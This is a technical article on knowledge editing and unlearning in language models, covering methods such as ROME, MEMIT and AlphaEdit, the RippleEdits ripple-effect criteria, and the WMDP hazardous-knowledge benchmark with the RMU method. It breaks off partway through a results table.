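# Testing Hazardous-Knowledge Unlearning with Ripple-Effect Evaluations from Knowledge Editing

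## Knowledge editing, unlearning and how each is scored

Knowledge editing means changing a chosen fact in a trained language model without retraining it. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge. Both fields exist because retraining a large language model on an enormous body of text is expensive. The model's knowledge is also spread over billions of numerical weights, so there is no single entry to correct or delete, as there would be in a database.

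Editing researchers mostly want to fix errors and outdated facts. Unlearning of language models grew largely out of privacy law, which in Europe and California lets people demand the deletion of their data. Researchers have since applied it to copyrighted text and to hazardous knowledge, which could help someone cause mass harm, mainly in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They usually score the removal of hazardous knowledge with one test of the removed topic and one of general ability. Editing researchers have developed finer tests of how a change affects neighbouring facts, and researchers could also run these on an unlearned model.

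### A fact, an edit and a removal

Editing researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the Space Needle, an observation tower in Seattle:

(Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle)

A researcher can test whether a model holds this fact by prompting it with "The Space Needle is located in the city of" and checking which next word the model gives the highest probability.

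An edit swaps the object, say from Seattle to Paris. Researchers often choose a false object because a model that answers "Paris" afterwards almost certainly got it from the edit. A removal takes Seattle away without replacing it. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as one optimisation problem with different targets. Editing pulls the model's answers towards a probability distribution that favours the new object, and unlearning pulls them towards a neutral one. Both use the same two penalties, one for disturbing answers that should stay and one for changing the weights too much.

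Triples have a direction. Meng and colleagues found that editing a model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output when the prompt starts with Seattle and the model must supply the landmark, so changing both takes two edits. Hazardous knowledge is also much less neatly structured than a triple. It includes explanation and know-how, and researchers normally specify it with a set of documents or questions.

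### The two goals

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, call the set of questions that an edit ought to affect its scope. With f₀ for the original model and x for a question, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, write the goals of the two fields in this form:

$$
f_{\text{edited}}(x)
\begin{cases}
= y_{\text{new}} & \text{if } x \text{ is in scope}\\
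= f_0(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is out of scope}
\end{cases}
\qquad
f_{\text{unlearned}}(x)
\begin{cases}
\neq y_{\text{old}} & \text{if } x \text{ is in scope}\\
= f_0(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is out of scope}
\end{cases}
$$

The lower lines are identical, but the upper line is an equation for editing and only an inequality for unlearning. When asked which city the Space Needle is in, the edited model has to answer "Paris", while the unlearned model can meet the goal with "Chicago", "I don't know" or nonsense. A badly damaged model therefore satisfies the upper line easily, and only the lower line rules it out. Li and colleagues make the inequality stricter by setting a refusal as the target answer.

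Neither formula specifies which questions are in scope. Rewordings clearly are, but the editing formula cannot handle a related question such as which country the Space Needle is in. If the tower is in Paris, the answer should be France, but the formula assigns the answer "Paris" to everything in scope. The change of country is an implied change, meaning a change to a related fact that follows from the edited one. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the full set of these wanted changes the ripple effect of an edit. Some unlearning researchers use the same phrase for damage that spreads to knowledge that should stay intact.

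In unlearning, two datasets usually define the scope. The forget set holds the text or questions whose knowledge the model should lose, and the retain set holds those whose knowledge it should keep. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They trained a model on all of them, then set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 authors while keeping the rest. Hazardous knowledge can't be separated this cleanly from harmless knowledge, because the same page of ordinary virology can help answer both a harmless question and a dangerous one.

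### How the methods work

Locate-and-edit methods find the weights that seem to carry a fact and overwrite them. Meng and colleagues scrambled the subject's name inside a running model, so that it lost the answer, and then restored the original internal values piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. Over 1,000 facts, the decisive values lay in the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers, at the end of the subject's name. (A feed-forward block is the part of a layer that processes each position in the text separately.)

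Their method, ROME, treats a weight matrix W in one such block as a lookup table. A vector k for "Space Needle" goes in, and a vector v = Wk with the stored information comes out. ROME changes W so that k returns a new v that leads the model to output "Paris", while affecting other entries as little as possible. MEMIT, from the same group, spreads the change over several layers and can write thousands of facts at once.

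*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a safeguard to this approach. It collects the k vectors of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and projects the weight change Δ so that ΔK₀ is zero or very nearly zero. Then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so the block's output for those facts stays the same. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) found that performance was stable up to 3,000 successive edits but worse after about 5,000.

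Side-memory methods leave the original weights unchanged. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies one feed-forward matrix, writes the edits into the copy, and trains a router that sends questions resembling an edit through the copy and all others through the original. Using this design to remove a fact would leave that fact in the original matrix.

Gradient ascent is the simplest unlearning method. Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its training text, and gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set. Gradient difference adds a term for the retain set, so training minimises −L(forget) + L(retain). The loss has no upper limit, which can make training unstable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that under plain gradient ascent, general performance quickly fell to zero and the output became gibberish.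 *Stable Forgetting* (2025) traces the instability to weights and gradients in the feed-forward blocks, which can grow uncontrollably. Gradient difference has the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation as a fix. It minimises the average, over the forget set, of

$$
\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r=\frac{\text{probability of the answer now}}{\text{probability of the answer in the original model}}
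$$

where β is a positive setting. The gradient of this expression is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). That factor equals 1 at the start. With β = 1 it is down to about 0.02 once an answer has become a hundred times less probable, so the push fades on examples that the model has already lost. With this loss Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results when forgetting half of the TOFU data, where earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

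The last family of methods targets the model's internal activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer, instead of the probabilities of its answers. Training pushes the activations for forget-set text away from their normal values and keeps the activations for other text close to their original values. RMU, the usual baseline for unlearning hazardous knowledge, belongs to this family.

### What the scores measure

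Editing has three standard scores, which Yao and colleagues define as averages over questions. Efficacy is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the exact question used in the edit. Generalisation is the share of reworded questions, such as "Which city would you visit to see the Space Needle?", to which the model gives the new answer. Locality is the share of out-of-scope questions that the edited model answers as the original did. Many papers call efficacy "reliability" and locality "specificity".

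| Questions | Editing score | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | Efficacy: new answer appears (high is good) | Forget accuracy: old answer still appears (low is good) |
| Rewordings of the target | Generalisation (high is good) | No standard partner |
| Everything else | Locality: answers stay the same (high is good) | Retained utility: answers are still correct (high is good) |

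Li and colleagues make the first and last pairings explicitly. The gap in the middle row is real, since a model can stop answering one wording of a question correctly but still answer another. The table omits implied changes. Yao and colleagues added a score for them, called portability. On GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, ROME reached 99% efficacy on a standard question set but only 51% on questions one reasoning step away from an edit. According to *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025), many editing studies do not measure portability.

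Locality corresponds only loosely to retained utility. Suppose a model answers 100 harmless questions before and after an intervention, and afterwards gets five wrong that it used to get right and five right that it used to get wrong. Its accuracy is unchanged, but its locality is 90% by the definition above, because ten answers have changed. If one counts only the losses, its locality is 95% at best.

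It also matters how close the facts that should stay unchanged are to the edited one. CounterFact, an editing test built by Meng and colleagues, uses near neighbours. After an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the locality questions are about other things in Seattle, and the model passes if it still gives "Seattle" a higher probability than "Paris". Efficacy is scored by a similar comparison, which is lenient because 2% for "Paris" against 1% for "Seattle" counts as success. ZsRE, an older question set, draws its locality questions from unrelated facts. Suresh and Hariharan used AlphaEdit to make 2,000 edits from each set to LLaMA3-8B, an open model from Meta. On CounterFact, efficacy reached 99% and generalisation 93%, while locality fell from 89% to 69%. On ZsRE, locality went from 32% to 33%. The two runs used different edits and scoring, so they are not cleanly comparable. But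 Meng and colleagues had already warned that ZsRE's locality score detects damage poorly, because damage is most likely on neighbouring subjects.

Maini and colleagues saw the same pattern in unlearning. They used gradient difference to remove ten invented authors from Llama-2-7B, then tracked the quality of its answers on three sets of questions, each less closely related to those authors than the last. Answers about the other invented authors deteriorated sharply, answers about real authors less so, and answers about world facts hardly at all, so a general-knowledge test alone would have caught very little of the damage.

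Tests of hazardous knowledge mostly offer four options per question, as Luo and colleagues do in their own benchmark, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. The target forget accuracy for complete removal is therefore 25% rather than zero. A score far below 25% would be suspicious, since a model needs some trace of the right answers to avoid them so reliably. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 55% corresponds to k = 40%. On 1,000 questions, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so 27% is consistent with guessing but 35% is not.

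A score of 25% proves little about unlearning by itself. A broken model that always picks the first option gets about 25% if the right answers are evenly spread. A model that still has the knowledge but no longer shows it on multiple-choice questions also gets about 25%.

### What a perfect result would look like

Ideally, an edited model would describe the world as it would be if the new fact were true. Cohen and colleagues accordingly define the ripple effect as all the changes needed to reflect the state of the world after the edit. That state is often hard to determine. If the Space Needle is in Paris, it could have been moved there or built there, and it may or may not still be a monument of the 1962 Seattle World's Fair. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of learning that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, which leaves open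 whether both are American, both Canadian or both something else. Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades without agreeing on a rule for choosing among the possible worlds.

Two studies use different methods to establish what should happen to related facts after an edit. Cohen and colleagues test only facts within two links of the edit, where the right answer is usually clear, under six criteria. Hase and colleagues built a small artificial setting, in which they trained language models from scratch on sentences generated from the database Wikidata and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model gave them the exact probability that each related fact should have after an edit, and the edited language models consistently failed to match those probabilities.

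For unlearning, the ideal is a model that never trained on the forget data. This standard is much more definite, because in principle one can train such a model and compare against it. Maini and colleagues did so by training a reference model on the retain set alone. For each forget-set question, they divided the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded right answer. They then tested statistically whether these ratios had the same distribution in the unlearned and reference models. When the task was to forget just two authors, the models from all four baseline methods were still distinguishable from the reference model at the 5% level.

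For knowledge from a model's original training, the same comparison would require a second full training run. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) consider that infeasible for large models. They distinguish suppression, where the old answer only stops appearing in response to ordinary questions, from true forgetting, where the model is equivalent to one that never saw the data. They conclude that none of the method families they reviewed achieves true forgetting.

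The retraining ideal can also conflict with unlearning's own goal function. Suppose the forget set contains every sentence that states where the Space Needle is, while the retain set keeps an article on the Seattle World's Fair that mentions the tower. A model trained only on the retain set might well work out the answer "Seattle". An unlearned model that did the same would meet the retraining standard perfectly but fail the goal function. Someone deleting a person's records under privacy law could reasonably accept the retraining standard. For hazardous knowledge, the goal function seems the right test, because the answer is dangerous whichever documents the model got it from.

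## RippleEdits and its six tests of what an edit should change

Until 2023, researchers tested knowledge editing mainly on two datasets, ZsRE and CounterFact. ZsRE consists of questions about single relations, such as "In which country is x?", and human-written paraphrases of them. CounterFact consists of false edits, such as moving the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Besides the three standard scores, CounterFact scores longer text on fluency, which falls when the output is repetitive, and on consistency, which in this example compares the model's text about the Louvre with Wikipedia text about things that really are in Rome.

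Neither collection tests the consequences of an edit. If an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, CounterFact has questions about other things in Paris, but none about which country the Louvre is now in. It also lacks locality questions about the Louvre itself, such as when it opened. Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits to fill both gaps. MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions, appeared in the same year.

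The older collections can also miss damage to the facts they do cover. Park, Kim and Jo (*SUIT*, 2025, a paper on an editing method of that name) used AlphaEdit to make 1,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B. Locality was 73% under the usual lenient comparison of probabilities, but 31% when the model had to generate the old answer.

ZsRE has a different problem, because models often answer its questions with a full sentence while the dataset expects only a name. Park and colleagues found that LLaMA3-8B generated the expected answers before any edit in only 144 of 19,086 cases. A locality score based on the expected answers therefore starts low and can't fall much, which probably explains why ZsRE locality barely moved in the reproduction study of AlphaEdit. Park and colleagues instead compared the edited model's answers with its answers before editing. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, the first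 token of the answer (a word or piece of a word) had changed on 69% of the locality questions.

### The six criteria

Cohen and colleagues write an edit as (e, r, o) → (e, r, o\*), where e is the subject, r the relation, o the old object and o\* the new one. They call the number of facts that should change as a result the edit's severity. An edit that moves Rome from Italy to France would be severe, because it also changes the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in Rome. Their running example, a milder edit, gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

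| Criterion | Question after the edit | Right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince | Implied change |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession | Implied change |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe | Implied change |
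| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe | Implied change |
| Preservation | Which sibling of Prince is not Nicholas Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, his real sister | Locality |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before | Locality |

Logical generalisation depends on rules about relations. "Sibling" is symmetric, so if Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Carminowe's sibling. "Location" is transitive, so if e is in o and o is in z, then e is in z.

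The two compositionality criteria use multi-hop questions. In compositionality I, the edited fact is the first hop, so the model has to go from Prince to his new sibling, Carminowe, and then to Carminowe's profession. In compositionality II, the edited fact is the last hop, so the model has to go from Paisley Park Records to its founder, Prince, and then to Carminowe.

Subject aliasing is the mildest kind of implied change because it tests the same fact with the subject under another name. It could equally be called generalisation. Preservation applies only to relations that can have several objects, such as "sibling". Relation specificity covers the other facts about the edited subject, which CounterFact leaves out.

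### How Cohen and colleagues built the tests

All the facts come from Wikidata, in three groups. Wikidata's editors had changed the 2,000 recent facts within a 250-day period after July 2022, so these edits give an older model true information. The 1,000 random facts concern subjects ranging from obscure to well known. The 1,000 popular facts concern subjects whose Wikipedia pages were among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month between 2020 and 2022. The random and popular edits are false. They replace the correct object with another of the same type, for example making London the capital of France instead of Paris. The paper's abstract gives a total of 5,000 edits, but the three groups add up to 4,000.

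For each of 54 relations, Cohen and colleagues wrote a sentence template and a list of the other relations that depend on it, with a rule for working out each new answer. Relations on the list produce logical-generalisation questions, and the others produce relation-specificity questions. Wikidata links from the new object give compositionality I questions, and links to the subject give compositionality II questions. Each edit has 19 to 27 questions on average, for a total of about 98,000. Preservation has only about one question for every two edits, so its scores are based on relatively little data.

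The tests stop two links away from the edit's subject or object because the possible consequences multiply. A popular subject has about 115 facts in Wikidata. If every fact led to an entity with 40 facts of its own, there would be 4,600 two-step paths and 184,000 three-step paths. Deciding automatically which distant facts should change is also hard. Changing France's capital should not affect the population of Poland, but RippleEdits has no questions of that kind. A later benchmark, RippleBench, measures accuracy at increasing distances from a removed topic.

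A model can't work out the consequences of an edit if it lacks the facts they depend on. Cohen and colleagues therefore kept only questions for which the model knew the necessary facts before the edit, and only edits that had worked. If an edit gave someone a new mother, for instance, they asked about the person's new siblings only after checking that the model could name that woman's children. This filter kept 29% of the questions in the recent group for GPT-2 XL, but 94% of those in the popular group for GPT-3. Each model therefore answers a different set of questions, so comparisons between models are rough.

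### The scores in 2023

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, a method that trains a second network to turn ordinary gradients into small local changes to the weights. On GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the accuracies averaged over the three groups of facts were:

| Method | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
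| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |

The last column shows that the model got about 62% of the relation-specificity questions wrong after a single ROME edit, even though the filter had kept only questions it answered correctly before the edit. This is probably because ROME reads its lookup vector k at the end of the subject's name. When the name comes first in the sentence, the model has not yet processed the relation at that point, so k is the same for "Prince's sibling is" and "Prince's mother is". An edit to one therefore also changes what the block returns for the other.

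Subject aliasing was much easier, with at least 87% accuracy in every setting. Logical generalisation depended heavily on how well known the subject was. ROME on GPT-J scored 54% on random facts and 5.5% on popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects have more related facts that need to change.

The best overall results came from a baseline that leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On average it beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA-7B. It wouldn't work for removing knowledge, though, because the old fact stays in the weights.

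### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods score much higher on RippleEdits, but mostly when they also edit the implied facts directly. The table gives accuracies for logical generalisation and relation specificity.

| Study | Method | Logical generalisation | Relation specificity | Edits implied facts directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | ROME | 26.5% | 37.6% | No |
| Park and colleagues | AlphaEdit | 21.0% | 59.7% | No |
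| Park and colleagues | SUIT | 25.7% | 50.0% | No |
| Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit* | MEMIT | 18.6% | 38.0% | No |
| Dong and colleagues | MEMIT with ChainEdit | 58.7% | 41.9% | Yes |
| Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* | AlphaEdit | 60.5% | 55.7% | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | Joint Neighborhood Optimization | 72.1% | 72.4% | Yes |

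The rows for Dong and colleagues and for Huang and colleagues come from LLaMA3-8B, and the ROME row comes from GPT-2 XL. All the newer studies used popular facts, but their protocols differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. The gap between the "No" and "Yes" rows is much larger. Methods that edit only the target still score around 20 to 25% on logical generalisation, as in 2023.

SUIT narrows an edit by removing the components that many subjects share from the vector k, and by confining the change in the model's activations to two directions, one that promotes the new answer and one that suppresses the old. On CounterFact, under the stricter scoring, SUIT reached 74% locality, compared with 31% for AlphaEdit. But on RippleEdits, its relation specificity was ten points lower than AlphaEdit's. This may be because the part of k that SUIT keeps is specific to the subject, and other facts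 about the same subject also depend on it. The RippleEdits comparison is weak evidence because it used only 100 edits. All three methods that Park and colleagues compared also scored exactly zero on compositionality II, where ROME had reached 38% in 2023, so something in the set-up may have depressed that score.

ChainEdit works out the implied facts before editing. Dong and colleagues searched Wikidata for chains of relations that often lead to the same entity as a single relation, then used a language model to select the rules that generally hold. One rule is that a person's mother is the father's spouse. If an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, ChainEdit queries the model for Carol's spouse, gets "Mary", and edits in both Carol as the father and Mary as the mother. Using ChainEdit with MEMIT tripled logical generalisation but lowered efficacy from 99.8% to 90.0%. With a variant of MEMIT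 that better handles several edits to one subject, efficacy was 98.2%. Dong and colleagues mined their rules for the relations that RippleEdits uses, so the gain may be smaller for relations without such rules.

Dong and colleagues also examined why the unaided methods fail. Some RippleEdits questions rely on a Wikidata fact that the model lacks, such as which city a university is in. When they added the missing fact to the prompt, accuracy rose from 33% to 68% on the two compositionality criteria combined, but only from 19% to 33% on logical generalisation. Failure to recall the connecting fact therefore seems to explain much of the difficulty with multi-hop questions, but much less of the difficulty with logical rules.

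Huang and colleagues treat the spread of an edit as a trade-off. They measured how often facts that should change did so, and how often the model lost nearby facts that should have stayed. Averaged over five methods on GPT-J, the rates were 63% and 65%. AlphaEdit had the highest loss rate, 71%, despite its safeguard for existing facts. Their own method plans the edit and its implied changes together. For each fact i that should change, it chooses a new output vector vᵢ by minimising

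$$
\sum_i -\log P(o_i^*\mid v_i)\;+\;\alpha\sum_i (1+d_i)\,\lVert v_i-Wk_i\rVert^2\;+\;\beta\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}\,\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert^2 .
$$

The first term rewards the right new object. The second penalises large changes, more heavily when dᵢ is high, meaning that kᵢ points in nearly the same direction as the k of a fact that should stay. The third discourages very different outputs for facts with similar k vectors, since a single weight matrix can produce such outputs only if it changes a lot. In an experiment on LLaMA3-8B, dropping the second term cut relation specificity from 72% to 56%, and dropping the third cut logical generalisation from 72% to 61%. The method also rejects edits whose planned vectors fail to produce the intended answers, about 4% of requests. Huang and colleagues gave every competing method the implied facts to edit as well, which is why AlphaEdit scores 60.5% here and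 21% in the test by Park and colleagues.

### Why an edit reaches some facts and not others

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed that an edit spreads between facts that the model stores in similar weights. Their measure, GradSim, compares two facts x and y, each with a question q and an answer a:

$$
\text{GradSim}(x,y)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x\mid q_x),\;\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y)\big)
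$$

Each gradient lists how much a small change in each weight would raise the probability of the answer. If the two gradients point the same way, a small change that makes one answer more likely also makes the other more likely.

GradSim correlated with success on the four implied-change criteria for ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, with a Pearson coefficient of up to 0.85. It had no significant correlation with results on preservation and relation specificity, so it is of little use for predicting collateral damage. The data also fall into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Such clustering can produce a high correlation even if GradSim and success are only weakly related within each cluster.

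Their examples show that the way models store facts can differ greatly from how those facts relate logically. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the plain and negated sentences were very similar. The edited models also tended to answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic" when asked which language he speaks. In a bilingual Chinese and English model, gradients for the same fact in the two languages had almost nothing in common, and edits made in one language mostly failed to carry over to the other.

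Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, use the model's internal activations instead. Their measure, CLaRE, is the cosine between two facts' activation vectors, each taken at the end of the subject's name in the last layer that seems to hold facts. They tested three models and five editing methods, with 1,000 pairs of facts per model, and compared CLaRE with how far editing one fact moved the model's output on the other. The Spearman correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim.

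That does not make CLaRE a better predictor of implied changes. Both studies are purely correlational, and they measured different things. Baser and colleagues measured the size of any unintended change, which they call a "ripple effect", whereas Qin and colleagues tested whether related facts changed correctly. Baser and colleagues also chose their pairs to cover a wide range of effect sizes, which tends to raise a correlation. Their layer-by-layer analysis gives only 0.62 to 0.71 for LLaMA3-8B, while their main results give 0.80 to 0.88 on the same measure.

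RippleEdits may miss some collateral damage because it tests only facts within two links of an edit. Baser and colleagues' activation results for GPT-J include a cluster of 1,149 closely linked facts about 397 subjects, and 88% of the links joined facts about different subjects. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, found no consistent relation between how far a fact is from an edit in Wikidata and how much the edit damages it, though they tested only GPT-2 XL.

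### When the right consequence is undefined

A benchmark of implied changes depends on knowing what follows from an edit, which Hase and colleagues argue is often undefined. They cite the problem of choosing among possible worlds, and they also point out that background beliefs vary from model to model and affect what a model should conclude from a new fact. An edit also comes without a source or an explanation. Someone who heard that the Space Needle was in London would want to know who said so and how it got there, and the answers would affect what else they came to believe.

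RippleEdits is inconsistent about whether adding a sibling should change a person's mother. In the illustration of relation specificity, Prince's mother stays the same after an edit makes Carminowe his sibling. But when Cohen and colleagues describe how they generated the tests, they give a rule for sibling edits under which a person takes on the new sibling's mother. Either could be right. If Carminowe is a half-brother on the father's side, both mothers can stay the same. If he is a full brother, one of the two mothers has to change, and the edit doesn't determine which.

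ChainEdit, by Dong and colleagues, makes this ambiguity explicit but does not resolve it. For the similar rule that siblings share a father, it stores both possible updates, one that changes Alice's father to match Carol's and one that changes Carol's to match Alice's, and leaves the choice to a user or another program.

The objection seems right about only part of RippleEdits. If the edit holds, Carminowe's sibling is Prince, whichever of Carminowe's names is used. The recent facts are true, so the actual world determines what follows from them. The objection applies mainly to false edits of facts that logical rules connect to several others. Some answers marked wrong on logical generalisation may therefore be defensible, but this can hardly explain the failures on relation specificity, most of which are losses of true facts.

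### The six criteria for a deletion

Unlearning avoids this objection because it aims to leave the model with no answer, so nobody has to decide what is true instead. The objection would apply if the model were meant to deny the fact, because, as Hase and colleagues point out, claims of the form "It is not the case that X" usually leave many possibilities open. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, for example, we can't tell where he or she lives instead. One drawback of aiming for no answer is that many questions no longer have a correct answer to score.

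Suppose a researcher wants a model to forget that Prince was born in Minneapolis. The preservation row requires a relation with several objects, so its example is making the model forget that a particular person is Prince's sibling.

| Criterion | Question after the deletion | What counts as success | Correct answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | In which US state was Prince born? | Unclear | Disputed |
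| Compositionality I | Which river runs through the city where Prince was born? | Not "the Mississippi" | No |
| Compositionality II | Where was the founder of Paisley Park Records born? | Not "Minneapolis" | No |
| Subject aliasing | Where was Prince Roger Nelson born? | Not "Minneapolis" | No |
| Preservation | Who are Prince's other siblings? | The remaining siblings | Yes |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before | Yes |

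The preservation and relation specificity tests carry over to unlearning almost unchanged and still detect collateral damage, but preservation needs new wording. Cohen and colleagues' template names the edited object, as in "the sibling who is not Nicholas Carminowe", so using it for a deletion would put the forgotten name back into the prompt.

Subject aliasing and the two compositionality criteria become tests for incomplete removal. They no longer have a right answer, and a model passes by not giving the forbidden one, so a broken model passes them all. One remedy is to ask about the other half of each multi-hop question separately. The model should still know which river runs through Minneapolis and who founded Paisley Park Records. If it answers both correctly but can no longer connect Prince to the Mississippi, the deletion has probably removed the target fact without damaging related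 knowledge.

Logical generalisation fares worst when applied to deletion. If an edit changes Prince's birthplace from Minneapolis to Rome, his country of birth should become Italy. If a deletion removes Minneapolis, it is still true that he was born in Minnesota, and whether the model should keep that fact depends on the reason for the deletion. Keeping the state might be harmless for a privacy request, but a partial answer about hazardous knowledge could still help an attacker.

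Deletion also needs different scoring rules. A question that the model could never answer counts against an editing method, but it would count in favour of a deletion method because the forbidden answer does not appear. The filter on prior knowledge is therefore even more important for deletion. Abstaining counts as an error in editing, but on a deletion test of aliasing or compositionality, only repeating the original answer would count as a failure. When Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from LLaMA-7B after ROME edits, the model had abstained in 45%, given a wrong object or unrelated text in 34.5%, and repeated the original answer in 20.5%.

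For hazardous knowledge, subject aliasing would mean asking about the same pathogen under another name, and relation specificity would mean asking harmless questions about it, such as how biologists classify it. But relation specificity can conflict with deletion. After Prince's birthplace, Minneapolis, is deleted, the model can still derive it if it retains both the name of the hospital where he was born and the city that hospital is in. Relation specificity requires keeping the hospital's name, but complete removal requires deleting at least one of those two facts.

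## WMDP and the standard test for removing hazardous knowledge

The usual benchmark for removing hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced it together with the unlearning method RMU. WMDP covers whole fields of knowledge instead of single facts, and it lacks the aliases, multi-hop questions and neighbouring facts that RippleEdits includes for each edit.

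### How the questions were made

WMDP consists of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them from threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take. The cybersecurity questions, for instance, follow the stages of an intrusion. Many of the biology questions come from open-access research papers. An early announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives the total as 4,157, a figure that is still cited.

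Publishing dangerous questions would create a risk, so Li and colleagues excluded every question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and two further experts checked each biology and chemistry question. WMDP is therefore a proxy that measures knowledge close to the dangerous kind, on the assumption that a model with one kind tends to have the other. Li and colleagues tested this assumption on 122 biology questions that they had held back as too sensitive. Zephyr-7B, an open model, scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports the proxy reasonably well in biology, although the private questions were written through the same process as the public ones and may share sources with them.

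WMDP is also a proxy because recognising the right answer among four options is much easier than guiding someone through a long project. Li and colleagues warn that relying on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety.

### What RMU trains on

RMU never trains on the WMDP questions. Li and colleagues kept them out because a developer would want to remove a whole field of knowledge by training on a limited sample of it.

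The biology forget set is very close to the test. It consists of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, including the papers the experts used to write the questions. A low score on WMDP biology therefore shows that forgetting generalises from a paper to questions about that paper. It is weaker evidence that a model has forgotten hazardous biology that appears only in other papers.

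For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues collected passages from GitHub by keyword search, had a language model rate each one from 0 to 10 for technical detail about attacks, and kept those rated 9 or higher. They did not apply RMU to chemistry, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

Later studies do not always keep the test questions out of training. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) appears to use WMDP questions with their answers as forget examples, so its scores may partly reflect training on the test questions.

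### The RMU loss

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the activations at one layer of the model. Let h(t) be the activation vector for token t in the model during training, and h₀(t) the vector for the same token in a frozen copy of the original. Training minimises

$$
\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{t\,\in\,\text{forget}}\,\lVert h(t)-c\,u\rVert^2}_{\text{forget term}}
\;+\;\alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{t\,\in\,\text{retain}}\,\lVert h(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2}_{\text{retain term}}
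$$

Here u is a random vector of length 1, fixed throughout training, and c sets the target vector's length. The forget term would reach zero if every token of hazardous text produced the same vector, c·u. The later layers would then receive nothing that distinguishes one hazardous sentence from another. The retain term keeps the activations for other text where they were. The weight α balances the two terms, and Li and colleagues set it to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B.

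An earlier version of the method, called CUT, pushed activations towards those of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues switched to a random direction after finding that the gain came from making the activations larger and that the direction hardly mattered. They attribute this to later layers struggling to process unusually large activations.

RMU changes only the feed-forward weights in the chosen layer and the two before it. In Zephyr-7B these are layers 5 to 7, so every later layer keeps its original weights. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it.

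The choice of retain set strongly affects collateral damage. Li and colleagues compiled retain sets of general biology and ordinary computing, but RMU performed better when the retain text was very different from the forget text, since similar text risked reteaching the model the removed knowledge. They therefore used general Wikipedia articles, so the retain term does little to protect the model's knowledge of ordinary virology.

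### Scores before and after

The usual retain test is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Li and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent, before and after RMU:

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
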